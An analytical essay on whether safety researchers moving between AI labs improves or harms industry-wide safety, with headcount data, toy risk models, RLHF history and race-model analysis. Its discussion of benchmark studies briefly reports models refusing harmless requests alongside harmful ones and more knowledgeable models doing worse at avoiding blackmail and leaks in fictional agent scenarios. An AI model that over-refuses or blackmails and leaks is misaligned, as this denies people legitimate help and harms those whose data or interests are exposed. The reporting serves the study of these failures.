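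Johannes Heidecke resigned days after Achiam. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 and had run safety systems since 2024, overseeing alignment work and tests of dangerous capabilities. His teams now report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain is interim head of safety systems. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo seen by WIRED, writing that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often.

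Glaese was already head of alignment, so the safety teams have a manager from their own field. But if Jain wants more time for a test, she has to ask someone who is also responsible for the research schedule.

By October 2026, three and a half years at OpenAI had made David Robinson one of its longest-serving employees, he wrote in a resignation essay quoted by thezvi. He had led the drafting of the company's current frontier safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. OpenAI has grown quickly, so most of its staff would be recent arrivals even if nobody had left. Still, few people there can now remember why the company adopted a given safety rule, and Robinson's departure leaves even fewer.

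### What OpenAI kept and rebuilt

OpenAI replaced some of the people it lost. It hired Scandinaro from Anthropic to run preparedness. In 2024 it also set up a safety and security committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. In March 2026 it told a Bloomberg columnist, whose article Mint reprinted, that it had large and growing teams working on safety. It gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether those teams are larger than they were before the 2024 departures or are still replacing the people who left.

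OpenAI has also kept publishing safety research. In one informal classification of the labs' publications, OpenAI did much better than its reputation would suggest, and its safety output was increasing. The differences between the labs were small enough that the margins of error overlapped or nearly did. The classification counted papers without judging their quality, and its compiler noted that critics see some of OpenAI's work as derivative of Anthropic's. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep employing safety researchers. Goldman points out that some of the best ways of keeping today's models from writing malware or using racist language came from researchers whose main concern was AGI.

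The first large departure fits Hirschman's pattern less well than people often assume. A participant in an online discussion of Anthropic's founding wrote that OpenAI's main alignment team, excluding interpretability, had seven people when the founders left at the end of 2020. They said that four of the seven were still at OpenAI and none had gone to Anthropic. They accepted that the picture might change if seniority counted for more, as it should in an argument about influence.

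If departures had cost the safety staff their influence, OpenAI should have overruled its testers more often afterwards. The public record is too limited to show that it did. OpenAI put the launch ahead of testers' concerns with GPT-4o, whose nine-day test took place before Leike resigned. It did so again in April 2025, after the departures, when it released a model although some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt "off". CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits* quotes the company's later admission that "this was the wrong call".

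### How concentrated safety staff are

The pessimistic view also depends on the leavers ending up at the same lab, and Anthropic is the obvious candidate. No lab publishes a count of its safety staff, and several outside estimates of Anthropic's share differ widely because they count different people.

The highest figure comes from an online argument about Anthropic's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long prioritized AI risk. One contributor wrote that more than half of the movement's safety people, weighted by talent, were Anthropic employees. When challenged, the contributor put the share at around 55%, based on spreadsheets compiled over several years and checked informally with other people. The figure leaves out safety researchers with no connection to the movement, and it depends on one person's opinion of who is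 talented. The challenger doubted that it would hold if it included people in non-technical work.

A count from March 2026 covers a broader group. For her column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) asked four labs how many people they employed on safety. They declined to answer, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373, or 32%.

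Glass.ai counted broadly, including safety fellows on temporary contracts, people who had taken part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), and staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all still said the numbers were too low. Anthropic said that all its key teams did safety work and that it was not "siloed into one function". If the count missed people at every lab, Anthropic's true share could be higher or lower than 32%.

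*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) uses a much narrower definition, people who work full time on technical safety research. It estimates that there are 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, which gives Anthropic 44% of the 90. The analysis draws on team pages, LinkedIn and published research, but its compiler described the final numbers as intuitive guesses. A commenter thought Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people, which would reduce Anthropic's share to 40% or less.

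The same dataset includes about 600 technical safety researchers, so around 85% work outside these four companies. Britain's AI Security Institute has 50, more than Anthropic. The dataset probably undercounts the labs, since Glass.ai found three times as many safety staff at Anthropic within about a year. But even if all four labs had three times the staff shown, most of the field would still work elsewhere. Anthropic probably has the largest safety staff of any lab, with between a third and a half of the labs' total.

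Data on moves suggest that Anthropic has been attracting people from its rivals, though none of the data separate safety researchers from other staff. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire invests in technology companies, so it is not a neutral observer, and its remark that Anthropic was "siphoning top talent" reads like promotion. The ratios also don't show how many people moved, and if they compare raw numbers they partly reflect size, because a large company has more people who can leave. SignalFire itself thought some of the imbalance with DeepMind was to be expected, because Anthropic is a fashionable start-up and DeepMind has a larger, long-serving staff. Non-compete agreements may also affect the ratios,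 since Fortune (2025) reported that rivals were using strict ones to keep researchers.

Fortune (2026) reported more recent figures from Zeki in August 2026. Anthropic was the most common destination for researchers and advanced engineers who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, taking 25% of them, but 21% went to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Google DeepMind was hiring about two people in these roles for each one who left, down from roughly 12. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

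All four companies were therefore still growing. If the others are getting weaker in safety, the reason is which people leave, and a count of engineers would not show that.

### Whether too many people choose Anthropic

The best-known case for distributing safety researchers differently among labs is *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, by the alignment researcher Mark Xu. Xu thought Anthropic had a stronger safety culture than Google DeepMind and was therefore a more pleasant place for a safety researcher to work. People choose an employer partly for such reasons, but they may do more good elsewhere. Xu had also heard that many people joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind, though he had no first-hand evidence of this. Location had once been a good reason to prefer Anthropic, but DeepMind had since started a safety team in the San Francisco Bay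 Area.

His argument for Google DeepMind was mostly about computing power. Google owns its computers and employs many talented people, so it might end up with the most capable models. Anthropic rents its computers and could be in trouble if a supplier such as Amazon built a rival lab and kept the machines for itself. A weak safety department at the company with the most capable models would be a serious problem, however good the departments were elsewhere. In October 2026 it was still unclear which company that would be. thezvi thought Google's new model, Argon, might make the company more competitive, but that it was too early to judge.

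Xu admitted that safety researchers at Google DeepMind would face more politics and bureaucracy and might get less done. He gave this limited weight because he doubted that most of a researcher's impact comes from the research itself. He also thought that the choice between the two labs mattered less than the choice between a lab and an independent organisation. He warned that after an AI disaster the public might see anyone who had worked at a lab as "corrupted", just as some people would distrust a former oil company employee who had tried to reduce its emissions. A commenter replied that Christiano, Irving and Barnes had all gone from labs to respected posts outside them. Xu answered that he was worried about how people would see lab staff in future.

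Other replies defended the concentration at Anthropic. One commenter argued that strong researchers improve when they work in the same place, because they teach each other and criticise each other's work. The commenter also guessed that Anthropic gave each safety researcher more computing power. Xu put influence ahead of research, but the commenter thought this might also favour Anthropic, because Google DeepMind is much larger and more bureaucratic, and a newcomer might find Anthropic far easier to influence.

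A commenter called Ray went further. He had spent tens of hours trying to understand and influence the cultures of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He thought Anthropic's safety culture was not yet good enough but might become so, and that Google DeepMind was too large and complex for anyone to fix. He therefore preferred to help make Anthropic "the one actually good scaling lab". He found it hard to explain why having one such lab would be good for the world, which is a large gap in the argument. A good lab might show others what is possible or use its position to push for regulation, but it would not directly prevent an accident at a lab with a poor safety culture.

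Some replies supported Xu. One commenter said that people underrated Google DeepMind, whose chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had backed an international AI research body modelled on CERN and whose governance team had written about international coordination. The commenter added that Google has the final say over DeepMind, so it is unclear how much these views matter. Members of DeepMind's safety teams joined the discussion to invite applications, and Xu credited Neel Nanda, who works there, with inspiring the post. These employees know the company well but had an interest in the outcome.

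Another commenter thought that alignment research is valuable wherever people do it, as long as they publish it. If so, the choice of lab matters much less. But Fortune reports that Google DeepMind has tightened its publication rules, and if the lab publishes less alignment research as a result, more of the benefit stays there. Zeki's researchers suspect that the tighter rules have also made the lab less attractive to people who want to publish.

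In June 2026, the machine-learning researcher Andreas Kirsch made a related case for concentration when he argued for helping the best-governed lab keep its lead. His argument adds a reason that Ray could not quite give. A careful lab has time to spend on safety when it is ahead, but it has little effect on what the most capable models do if it is behind. The argument depends on someone correctly identifying the best-governed lab, and on that lab staying well governed once it is ahead.

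Most people who argue this way have Anthropic in mind, and its governance has serious critics. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum discussion of the company's ethics, includes the charge that Anthropic has strong reasons to appear to share its staff's values, because it wants to retain them, but that nobody knows what it would do "when it matters most". Wiblin points to its lobbying. Under the draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating, the government could halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary personally took a detailed case to a single court in Washington, and any order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have barred US states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. A lab can test its models carefully and still oppose outside controls that would apply to all labs, including itself.

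*It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic* objects to the aim itself. It warns about concentrated power as well as accidents and misuse, and says that even actors who seem good might lock in their own values. On this view, a secure lead could make a well-governed lab dangerous.

Concentration may also make the field less independent. The contributor who estimated Anthropic's share at 55% worried mainly about deference, since people tend to defer to their employer more than to almost anyone else. Some of Anthropic's recruits come from organisations that might otherwise have scrutinised it. Carlsmith, for example, joined from a grant-making organisation. He shared his post about the move with both employers' communications staff before publishing it, though he stressed that he was speaking only for himself.

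### Forty researchers and four labs

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the two sides would have to agree on. Suppose 40 safety researchers work at four labs. Each lab has some chance of a serious accident, the accidents are independent, and one accident at any lab counts as a failure for the industry.

In the first version, each added safety researcher reduces a lab's accident risk by less than the one before. A lab with *n* safety researchers has an accident risk of 0.10/(1 + *n*/10), which is 10% with none, 5% with ten and 2% with 40. If each of the four labs has ten researchers, the chance that all four avoid an accident is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, which leaves an 18.5% chance of at least one. If all 40 work at one lab, the chance of avoiding an accident is 0.98 × 0.90³, or 71.4%, and the risk rises to 28.6%. The risk is higher because the first ten researchers at a lab remove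 five percentage points of risk, while the next 30 remove only three.

In the second version, a safety team of 25 or more people cuts its lab's risk from 10% to 1%, and a smaller team has no effect. Spreading the 40 researchers evenly now leaves every team too small to reduce risk, so the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.90⁴, or 34.4%. Putting all 40 at one lab lowers it to 27.8%.

| Researchers at each lab | Every researcher helps | A team needs 25 people |
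|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 18.5% | 34.4% |
| 25, 5, 5, 5 | 21.0% | 27.8% |
| 40, 0, 0, 0 | 28.6% | 27.8% |

The middle row does reasonably well in both versions. If a team needs 25 people, the last 15 of the 40 at the big lab add nothing there. If every researcher helps, those 15 do far more good at the other three labs. Someone who is unsure which version is right should therefore want one strong team first, and further recruits to go elsewhere after that. This favours Ray's advice until Anthropic's team is large enough, and Xu's from then on.

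In the discussion of Xu's post, a commenter called kave put the same question in terms of two kinds of process. In an O-ring process, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one weak part makes the whole thing fail, so a half-staffed safety team may be worth little more than none. In a Swiss cheese process, each layer of protection has holes, but a danger has to get through every layer, so each extra one helps. The first version of the calculation is closer to Swiss cheese, and the second is closer to an O-ring process inside each lab. kave added that people who believe in the O-ring picture might be less keen to work at any of these labs.

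The O-ring idea can also apply to the whole industry, where it has the opposite effect and gives a reason to spread safety staff across labs. Both versions of the calculation count one accident anywhere as a failure, so the weakest lab can ruin the result for everyone. This has to be weighed against any reason to keep a team together.

Current staff counts give some guidance on the threshold. Glass.ai's figures leave 254 safety staff for the three labs other than Anthropic, an average of 85 each. If a useful team needs 25 people, each of these labs could have one, and the case for more concentration is weak. However, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives OpenAI only 15 technical researchers, which would be too few for a team of that size. The threshold is also uncertain. Shlegeris's argument that ten committed people could achieve a lot implies that it is low or doesn't exist.

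The table also treats the four labs as equally dangerous, and Kirsch's argument gives a reason to question that. Suppose that only the leading lab's models are powerful enough to cause a disaster, and that the first risk formula holds. An even spread then gives a 5% risk whichever lab leads. If all 40 researchers work at Anthropic, the risk is 2% when Anthropic leads and 10% when another lab does. Concentration therefore lowers the risk only if Anthropic has more than a 62.5% chance of leading when models become that powerful, and Xu's point about rented computers is a reason to doubt that its chance is that high. The calculation also assumes that safety researchers have no effect on who leads, which is wrong if the people who move help their new employer build more capable models.

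## The view that capabilities travel with the same people

When a safety researcher changes labs, her new employer may use what she knows to build more powerful models as well as safer ones. If so, her move could improve the industry's safeguards but also make its systems more dangerous.

### What safety staff know about building models

Much safety work takes place in post-training, where developers also teach a model to write programs and solve problems. Both use the same software, data and reward methods, so a researcher who knows how to reward a model for refusing a dangerous request also knows much of how to reward it for fixing a bug. Vallone contributed to OpenAI's main models while doing safety work there. Schulman went to Anthropic to focus on alignment, but he also brought knowledge of capabilities, having co-led post-training at OpenAI and co-invented the reinforcement learning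 algorithm behind the first version of ChatGPT.

People who test models for dangerous abilities may learn less about training methods, but they know how good the next model is, and often which approaches the lab tried and dropped. A rival that learns an approach didn't work can save months.

Some safety methods also improve the product. A model that follows instructions and admits when it is unsure is both safer and easier to sell. A lab may therefore first adopt the parts of a new hire's knowledge that add most to capability.

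A lab's reputation for safety can also attract people who build models. Max Schwarzer, who had led post-training at OpenAI, moved in March 2026 to Anthropic, the lab best known for caution. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September over the danger of extinction from AI, had also worked on making models more capable. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes his statement that he had spent three years on pretraining, the main stage of a model's training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Neither case proves that Anthropic's reputation attracted them, since pay, colleagues and the quality of its models attract people too.

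The best-documented case of a safety researcher bringing a capability idea to a new lab is Geoffrey Irving's. Journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that he joined DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo he had brought with him. Its argument was that language alone might take AI a very long way and that larger language models would pay off. DeepMind put more resources into language models only after OpenAI unveiled GPT-3 in 2020, and Hao credits GPT-3 with persuading the lab.

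One objection to this view is that few lab employees work on safety. Glass.ai put the share at about 3% across four labs. Even if it missed two thirds of the safety staff, most of the people who could carry capability knowledge to a rival would be engineers with no safety role, so stopping safety researchers from moving would leave nearly all of that spread in place. Safety staff as a group can therefore account for only a limited share of it, though a single senior recruit might still make a difference to a lab that is behind.

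### RLHF as a test case

RLHF is the natural test of this view, because safety researchers developed it and it became part of the most successful AI product of its time. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the main early paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, in June 2017. Paul Christiano was the first author, and three of his five co-authors, Leike, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later worked at Anthropic.

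The method was designed to train systems on goals that nobody can write down as a formula, by learning the formula from people's choices. A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, gives each clip a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the person's choices. If clip A scores *a* and clip B scores *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is *eᵃ*/(*eᵃ* + *eᵇ*), so scores of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance. The system then learns to earn high scores, people compare some of its new clips, and the cycle repeats.

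The system learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach it to make a simulated robot do a backflip. The paper presented the need for so little feedback as an advance in itself, because it made human oversight practical for the best systems of the day. The method was therefore promising for both safety and practical use from the start.

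Amodei wanted to try the method on a more realistic problem. Hao writes that he needed a language model good enough for people to discuss their values with it, and that GPT-1 was too weak. He and other safety researchers worked with Alec Radford, who had built GPT-1, to train the larger models that led to GPT-2. Here the safety research was a reason to build a more capable model. In January 2020, Amodei, Brown and two other future Anthropic founders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, helped write a paper on scaling laws, which predict how a language model improves with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, so that it would have time to make the model safe. His critics reply that the published papers showed every competitor how to build such models.

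After Amodei's group left to found Anthropic, both labs had people who knew RLHF well. Leike had also joined OpenAI from DeepMind. In early 2022 OpenAI published its work on InstructGPT, with Leike and Christiano among the authors. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Anthropic published its own RLHF paper in April, reporting that the training made small models worse at standard language tests but improved large ones on almost all of them. At that scale, a safety method also improved capabilities.

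OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and said it had used nearly the same training methods as for InstructGPT. Google's leaders treated the launch as a "code red" and merged their AI efforts. They had earlier turned down a proposal from Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, to pool computing power for one giant model.

In this history, ChatGPT is closely connected to safety research but only loosely to staff moves. The method had been public since 2017, and OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT, was the lab Anthropic's founders had left. The moves probably mattered more to Anthropic, which had a working assistant by mid-2022. A new company without people who had already done this work at OpenAI would very likely have taken longer to build one.

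### Christiano's defence and his critics

Christiano defended his work in a January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that the simplest plausible approach to alignment is to have people evaluate what a model does and train it on their evaluations. This will run into trouble when people can no longer judge the model's work. Scalable oversight is an attempt to solve that problem, but researchers had to get the simple version working before they could study the problem properly.

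He thought the commercial effect of RLHF had been small, because companies could instead train a model to imitate examples of good answers, which in his view worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to become more important over time, but thought somebody else would certainly have developed it by then. He also expected safety researchers in general to add little to capability progress, because they were few and were not trying to speed it up. He thought that if nobody had made the models easy to use, people would have underestimated them for longer, and the eventual rush would have been more sudden.

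Critics commenting on the essay pointed to ChatGPT, which had brought a lot of money and attention to AI only weeks earlier. Christiano replied that its success had more to do with being a chatbot anyone could try than with RLHF. He thought a version trained only on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect. Other critics hold that RLHF removes a model's most embarrassing faults but leaves deeper ones, making the model easier to sell but not much safer.

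The InstructGPT results partly support both sides. Training on good examples alone produced a large improvement over GPT-3, as Christiano's argument requires, but people preferred the RLHF version. We can't know whether the public would have been just as impressed in 2022 by a model trained with the weaker method. His point about numbers is stronger as a general rule than as a defence of RLHF, since a few safety researchers can matter a great deal when they invent something every lab then uses. He did not claim that all such research is good, and he objected to the habit of treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment.

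### How far safety and capability scores overlap

If RLHF were an exception, safety recruits would bring little capability with them. One check is whether models that do well on safety tests are simply the more capable models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this for chat models from many developers. It combined 12 capability tests, such as school mathematics and medical questions, into one capability score per model, which accounted for about 70% of the differences between models on those tests. It then measured how well the models' ranking on each safety test agreed with their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

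| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in scalable oversight experiments) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks that get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
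| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. By that standard, around half of the safety tests mostly measured capability. A company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores on these tests as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

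Later measurements also show that the relation between safety and capability depends on the test. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 tests on 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Scores on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to each other, but the relation to capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusing harmful requests was separate from capability, and models that did it well also tended to refuse harmless requests. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

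In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. One of their tests, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if the record of an agent's actions shows something unsafe. Models' scores on safe and unsafe records together had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a standard knowledge test, but the correlation was only 0.16 for how often they correctly recognized safe records as safe. This second correlation was 0.85 for the first nine models and fell as the researchers added more, so results from a small set of models deserve little trust. More knowledgeable models also did somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios.

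These studies compare finished models, so they bear only indirectly on what happens when researchers change labs. A correlation of 0.79 on MT-Bench means that more capable models tend to give answers people like. It does not show that a researcher who improves those answers makes the model more capable, or that her next employer gains a more powerful model. The scalable oversight result is especially easy to misread, because researchers use QuALITY to test whether a weak supervisor can judge a stronger model's answers, not to improve the model's own accuracy.

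The results are more useful for judging which recruits carry the most risk. Capability alone did not make models more resistant to jailbreaks or less sycophantic, and it gave them more dangerous knowledge. A lab that hires a specialist in these problems therefore gains expertise it would not get by training a larger model. A specialist in making answers more helpful adds less that the lab would not get that way, and probably does more to speed the lab up.

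### Whether Anthropic's founding sped up the race

The criticism that staff moves spread capabilities is most serious for Anthropic's founders, because they left OpenAI and started another frontier lab. An ordinary recruit strengthens one lab at another's expense, while founders add a new competitor that hires engineers, buys chips and raises money of its own.

Shaya Zarkesh (2026) most recently made this charge in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published in November and revised on 1 December. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. He quit partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He thinks the company sped up the race by advancing the frontier and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. He adds that it accelerated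 China's AI development through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Zarkesh describes this as happening through a series of reasonable steps. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and later came to see advancing it as desirable. Someone who believes Anthropic is the most responsible lab has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to compromise on safety when caution would mean losing the lead. The same belief gives staff a reason to think badly of rivals, since Anthropic's speed is harder to justify if OpenAI can be trusted.

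He also credits the company with doing useful alignment research, letting in external evaluators, delaying its next big training run and moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety work. That last decision shows that knowledge can also flow from capability work to safety work, without anyone changing employer. Zarkesh saw firsthand how his colleagues reasoned, but he offers a judgement about the speed of the whole industry without measurements. Neither he nor Anthropic's defenders can observe a world without the company.

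Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, argues that some dangers appear only in large models, so safety researchers need access to such models, and that a lab at the frontier has more influence over industry norms and government policy. This case depends on the assumption that others will build powerful AI anyway. Samuel Marks, who leads scalable oversight at Anthropic, gave a less flattering version in a reply to Coxon, speaking in a personal capacity. TheWrap quotes him as saying that developers continue because of "commercial incentives and a belief that they are in a race" with less responsible developers.

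The events of 2022 show why this is hard to settle. Anthropic's decision that year to hold back its first Claude model counts in the company's favour. But Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that after OpenAI's staff heard Anthropic was developing a chatbot, OpenAI's leaders told employees to launch one within weeks. If their sources were right, Anthropic hurried OpenAI even while holding back its own model. The belief that others will race anyway is then partly self-fulfilling, because each lab that acts on it gives the others another reason to hurry.

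The decision to found Anthropic could still have been right. OpenAI was already training GPT-4 and would have released some assistant before long, and the founders could not have made OpenAI more careful just by staying if its leaders were determined to move fast. The two sides disagree about how many months Anthropic sped up AI development by and what the world gained in return, and neither side has a good estimate of either.

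### What two models of a race imply

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical reason to worry when a rival catches up. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is its probability of avoiding a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are to each other.

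Suppose every team knows how capable the others are. If the leader has a lead of *L* and takes precautions *P*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own precautions to just below *P* − *L*. Winning is then worth about *P* − *L* to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *P*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of hostility. The two are equal when *P* = *L*/*e*. If the leader took more precautions than that, the runner-up would prefer to gamble, so the leader sets *P* at *L*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

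In this model, with hostility of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader takes precautions of 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%. If a researcher takes know-how to the runner-up and the lead shrinks to 0.3, the risk doubles to 40%. If she instead joins the leader and the lead grows to 0.5, the risk falls to zero. A move to a lab far behind both has no effect as long as that lab stays behind. This is another reason to gather talent in the leading lab, though it won't reassure anyone who doubts that lab's motives.

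The model also covers the founding of a new lab, which adds a team. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each team's precautions are *m*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, and *m* is larger when skill matters more than risk-taking. With *m* and *e* both at 1, a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can instead reduce the risk if skill matters enough, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to cut precautions.

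People who change labs also bring information about their old employer's progress. Armstrong and colleagues found that risk is lowest when nobody has such information. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to maintain a slower pace. The difference is plausible, since a lab considering a slowdown wants to know that its rival is slowing down too. Zarkesh welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish a measure of how well its models predict text for much the same reason.

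However, *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out what a safety researcher is supposed to contribute. Its teams choose how careful to be, but they can't learn to get more safety for the same sacrifice in speed. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes that possibility. In its model, two states race to use a risky technology, and a disaster harms both. Their knowledge grows over time, and at each step a state can wait, use a powerful version that it understands poorly, or use a weaker version that it understands better.

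In this model, better safety knowledge makes any given version less dangerous, but it also makes a state more willing to use a powerful version it would otherwise have left alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab can launch a strong AI model with a 20% risk of disaster or a weak one with a 2% risk, and that it will accept up to 10% for the strong one. It launches the weak one. If a recruit then brings a method that cuts the strong model's risk to 8%, the lab launches the strong model, and the risk it runs rises from 2% to 8%. If the method had cut the risk to 1%, everyone would have been safer.

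If hostility between rivals made the same lab desperate enough to accept a 25% risk, it would have launched the strong model anyway, and the recruit would have lowered the risk from 20% to 8%. Safety knowledge is therefore more likely to help among bitter rivals, who are already taking the worst risks, than among moderately cautious ones, although hostility itself never makes things safer in the model.

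The two models also give different results for what happens when the side that is behind catches up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind does not use the risky technology if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable, so helping it catch up adds danger. But a capable and very hostile state will cut corners while it is behind, and the danger falls if it catches up. A researcher who brings capability to a lab in second place could therefore make the race safer if that lab was about to do something reckless.

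Stafford and colleagues wrote about governments competing for a decisive advantage, whereas AI labs release one model after another, answer to customers and courts, and can copy each other's products within months. Even so, RLHF fits the pattern well. It made chatbots presentable enough for OpenAI to offer one to the public, and hundreds of millions of people now use models that a more cautious company might not have released.

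### A break-even rule

A simple formula can show how much safety a recruit has to bring to make up for the capability that comes with her. Let a lab's hazard be the harm its models would do if its safeguards failed, and let its failure rate be how often they fail. Expected harm is the hazard multiplied by the failure rate. Suppose a newcomer multiplies the hazard by 1 + *c*, because the models become more powerful, and the failure rate by 1 − *s*, because the safeguards improve. Harm at the new lab then changes by a factor of (1 + *c*)(1 − *s*), and it falls only if

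*s* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

If she makes the new lab's models 5% more hazardous, she has to cut its failure rate by more than about 4.8%.

Her old lab may also become less safe without her. Let its harm rise by a fraction *d*. If the two labs began with equal harm, the total falls only if

(1 + *c*)(1 − *s*) + *d* < 1.

All the values in the table are invented.

| *c*: added hazard | *s*: fewer failures | *d*: harm added at old lab | Left side of the rule | Total harm |
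|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 4% | 0.985 | Falls |
| 5% | 10% | 6% | 1.005 | Rises |
| 1% | 10% | 6% | 0.969 | Falls |
| 15% | 10% | 4% | 1.075 | Rises |

The first two rows differ only in how much the old lab loses, which is enough to reverse the answer. The third row could describe a specialist in resisting jailbreaks who knows little about training, and the fourth could describe someone like Schulman, who knows a great deal about training. When the values are small, the rule is roughly that *s* must be larger than the sum of *c* and *d*.

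The rule also works for labs that start with different levels of harm. If the old lab began with *k* times the new lab's harm, *d* becomes *kd*. Suppose the researcher in the second row leaves a careful lab for one that does four times as much harm. Then *k* is 0.25, the left side is 0.96, and her move now lowers total harm. If the researcher in the first row instead moves from the careless lab to the careful one, *k* is 4, the left side is 1.105, and total harm rises. As with the safety floor, the direction of the move can matter more than the researcher's talent.

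The rule leaves out how other labs react, which *Racing to the Precipice* suggests could be the largest effect. It also treats *c* and *s* as separate. If a better safeguard persuades the lab to launch something more powerful, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, then raising *s* also raises *c*, and the improvement the lab sees in its own tests will overstate the benefit.

Nobody has measured *c*, *s* or *d* for a single move between AI labs, or the harm that each lab starts with. Measuring *c* requires knowing how good the new lab's models would have been without the recruit, and the correlations between safety and capability scores can't show that. A lab could get closer to measuring *s* by comparing failure rates before and after she arrives, but only if it kept everything else about its models and tests the same, which no frontier lab does for long. A lab that loses a good tester may never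 find out what she would have caught, so *d* is the hardest to observe.

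## The view that the employer, not the newcomer, sets safety practice

The break-even rule assumes that a recruit can lower her new lab's failure rate, but she may mostly be unable to, because the lab decides how she works. Its executives set launch dates and budgets, and its managers decide which work earns a promotion. Its software makes some tests easy to run and others nearly impossible. A tester who had a month to test each model at her old lab will do what she can in nine days if that is all her new lab allows, and after a few launches nine days may seem normal to her.

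If this view is right, staff moves do little to improve or worsen safety at either lab. In the rule, *s* is close to zero because the newcomer adapts to her new lab. The loss to her old lab, *d*, is also close to zero because her replacement adapts to the routines there. A careless lab could hire ten people from a careful one and stay careless. Decisions by a lab's leaders would matter far more. Examples include OpenAI's reorganisations of its safety teams and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its frontier safety framework, which applied to all staff wherever they had worked before.

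Nobody has published measurements of how safety researchers work before and after they change labs. Economists have done this for doctors and financial advisers, because insurers and regulators keep records of their work. The main difficulty is self-selection. If doctors who like to operate move to hospitals that operate a lot, they will resemble their new colleagues without having changed. A good study therefore follows the same person before and after a move, or looks at people who did not choose their new colleagues.

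### Doctors who move

American doctors treat similar patients very differently depending on where they work. In 2012 Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, spent $13,596 per person in the Miami region and $7,998 in the Minneapolis region, after adjustment for prices and for patients' age, race and sex. *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles* (Molitor, 2016) examines how much of the variation in treatment comes from the doctors and how much from their surroundings.

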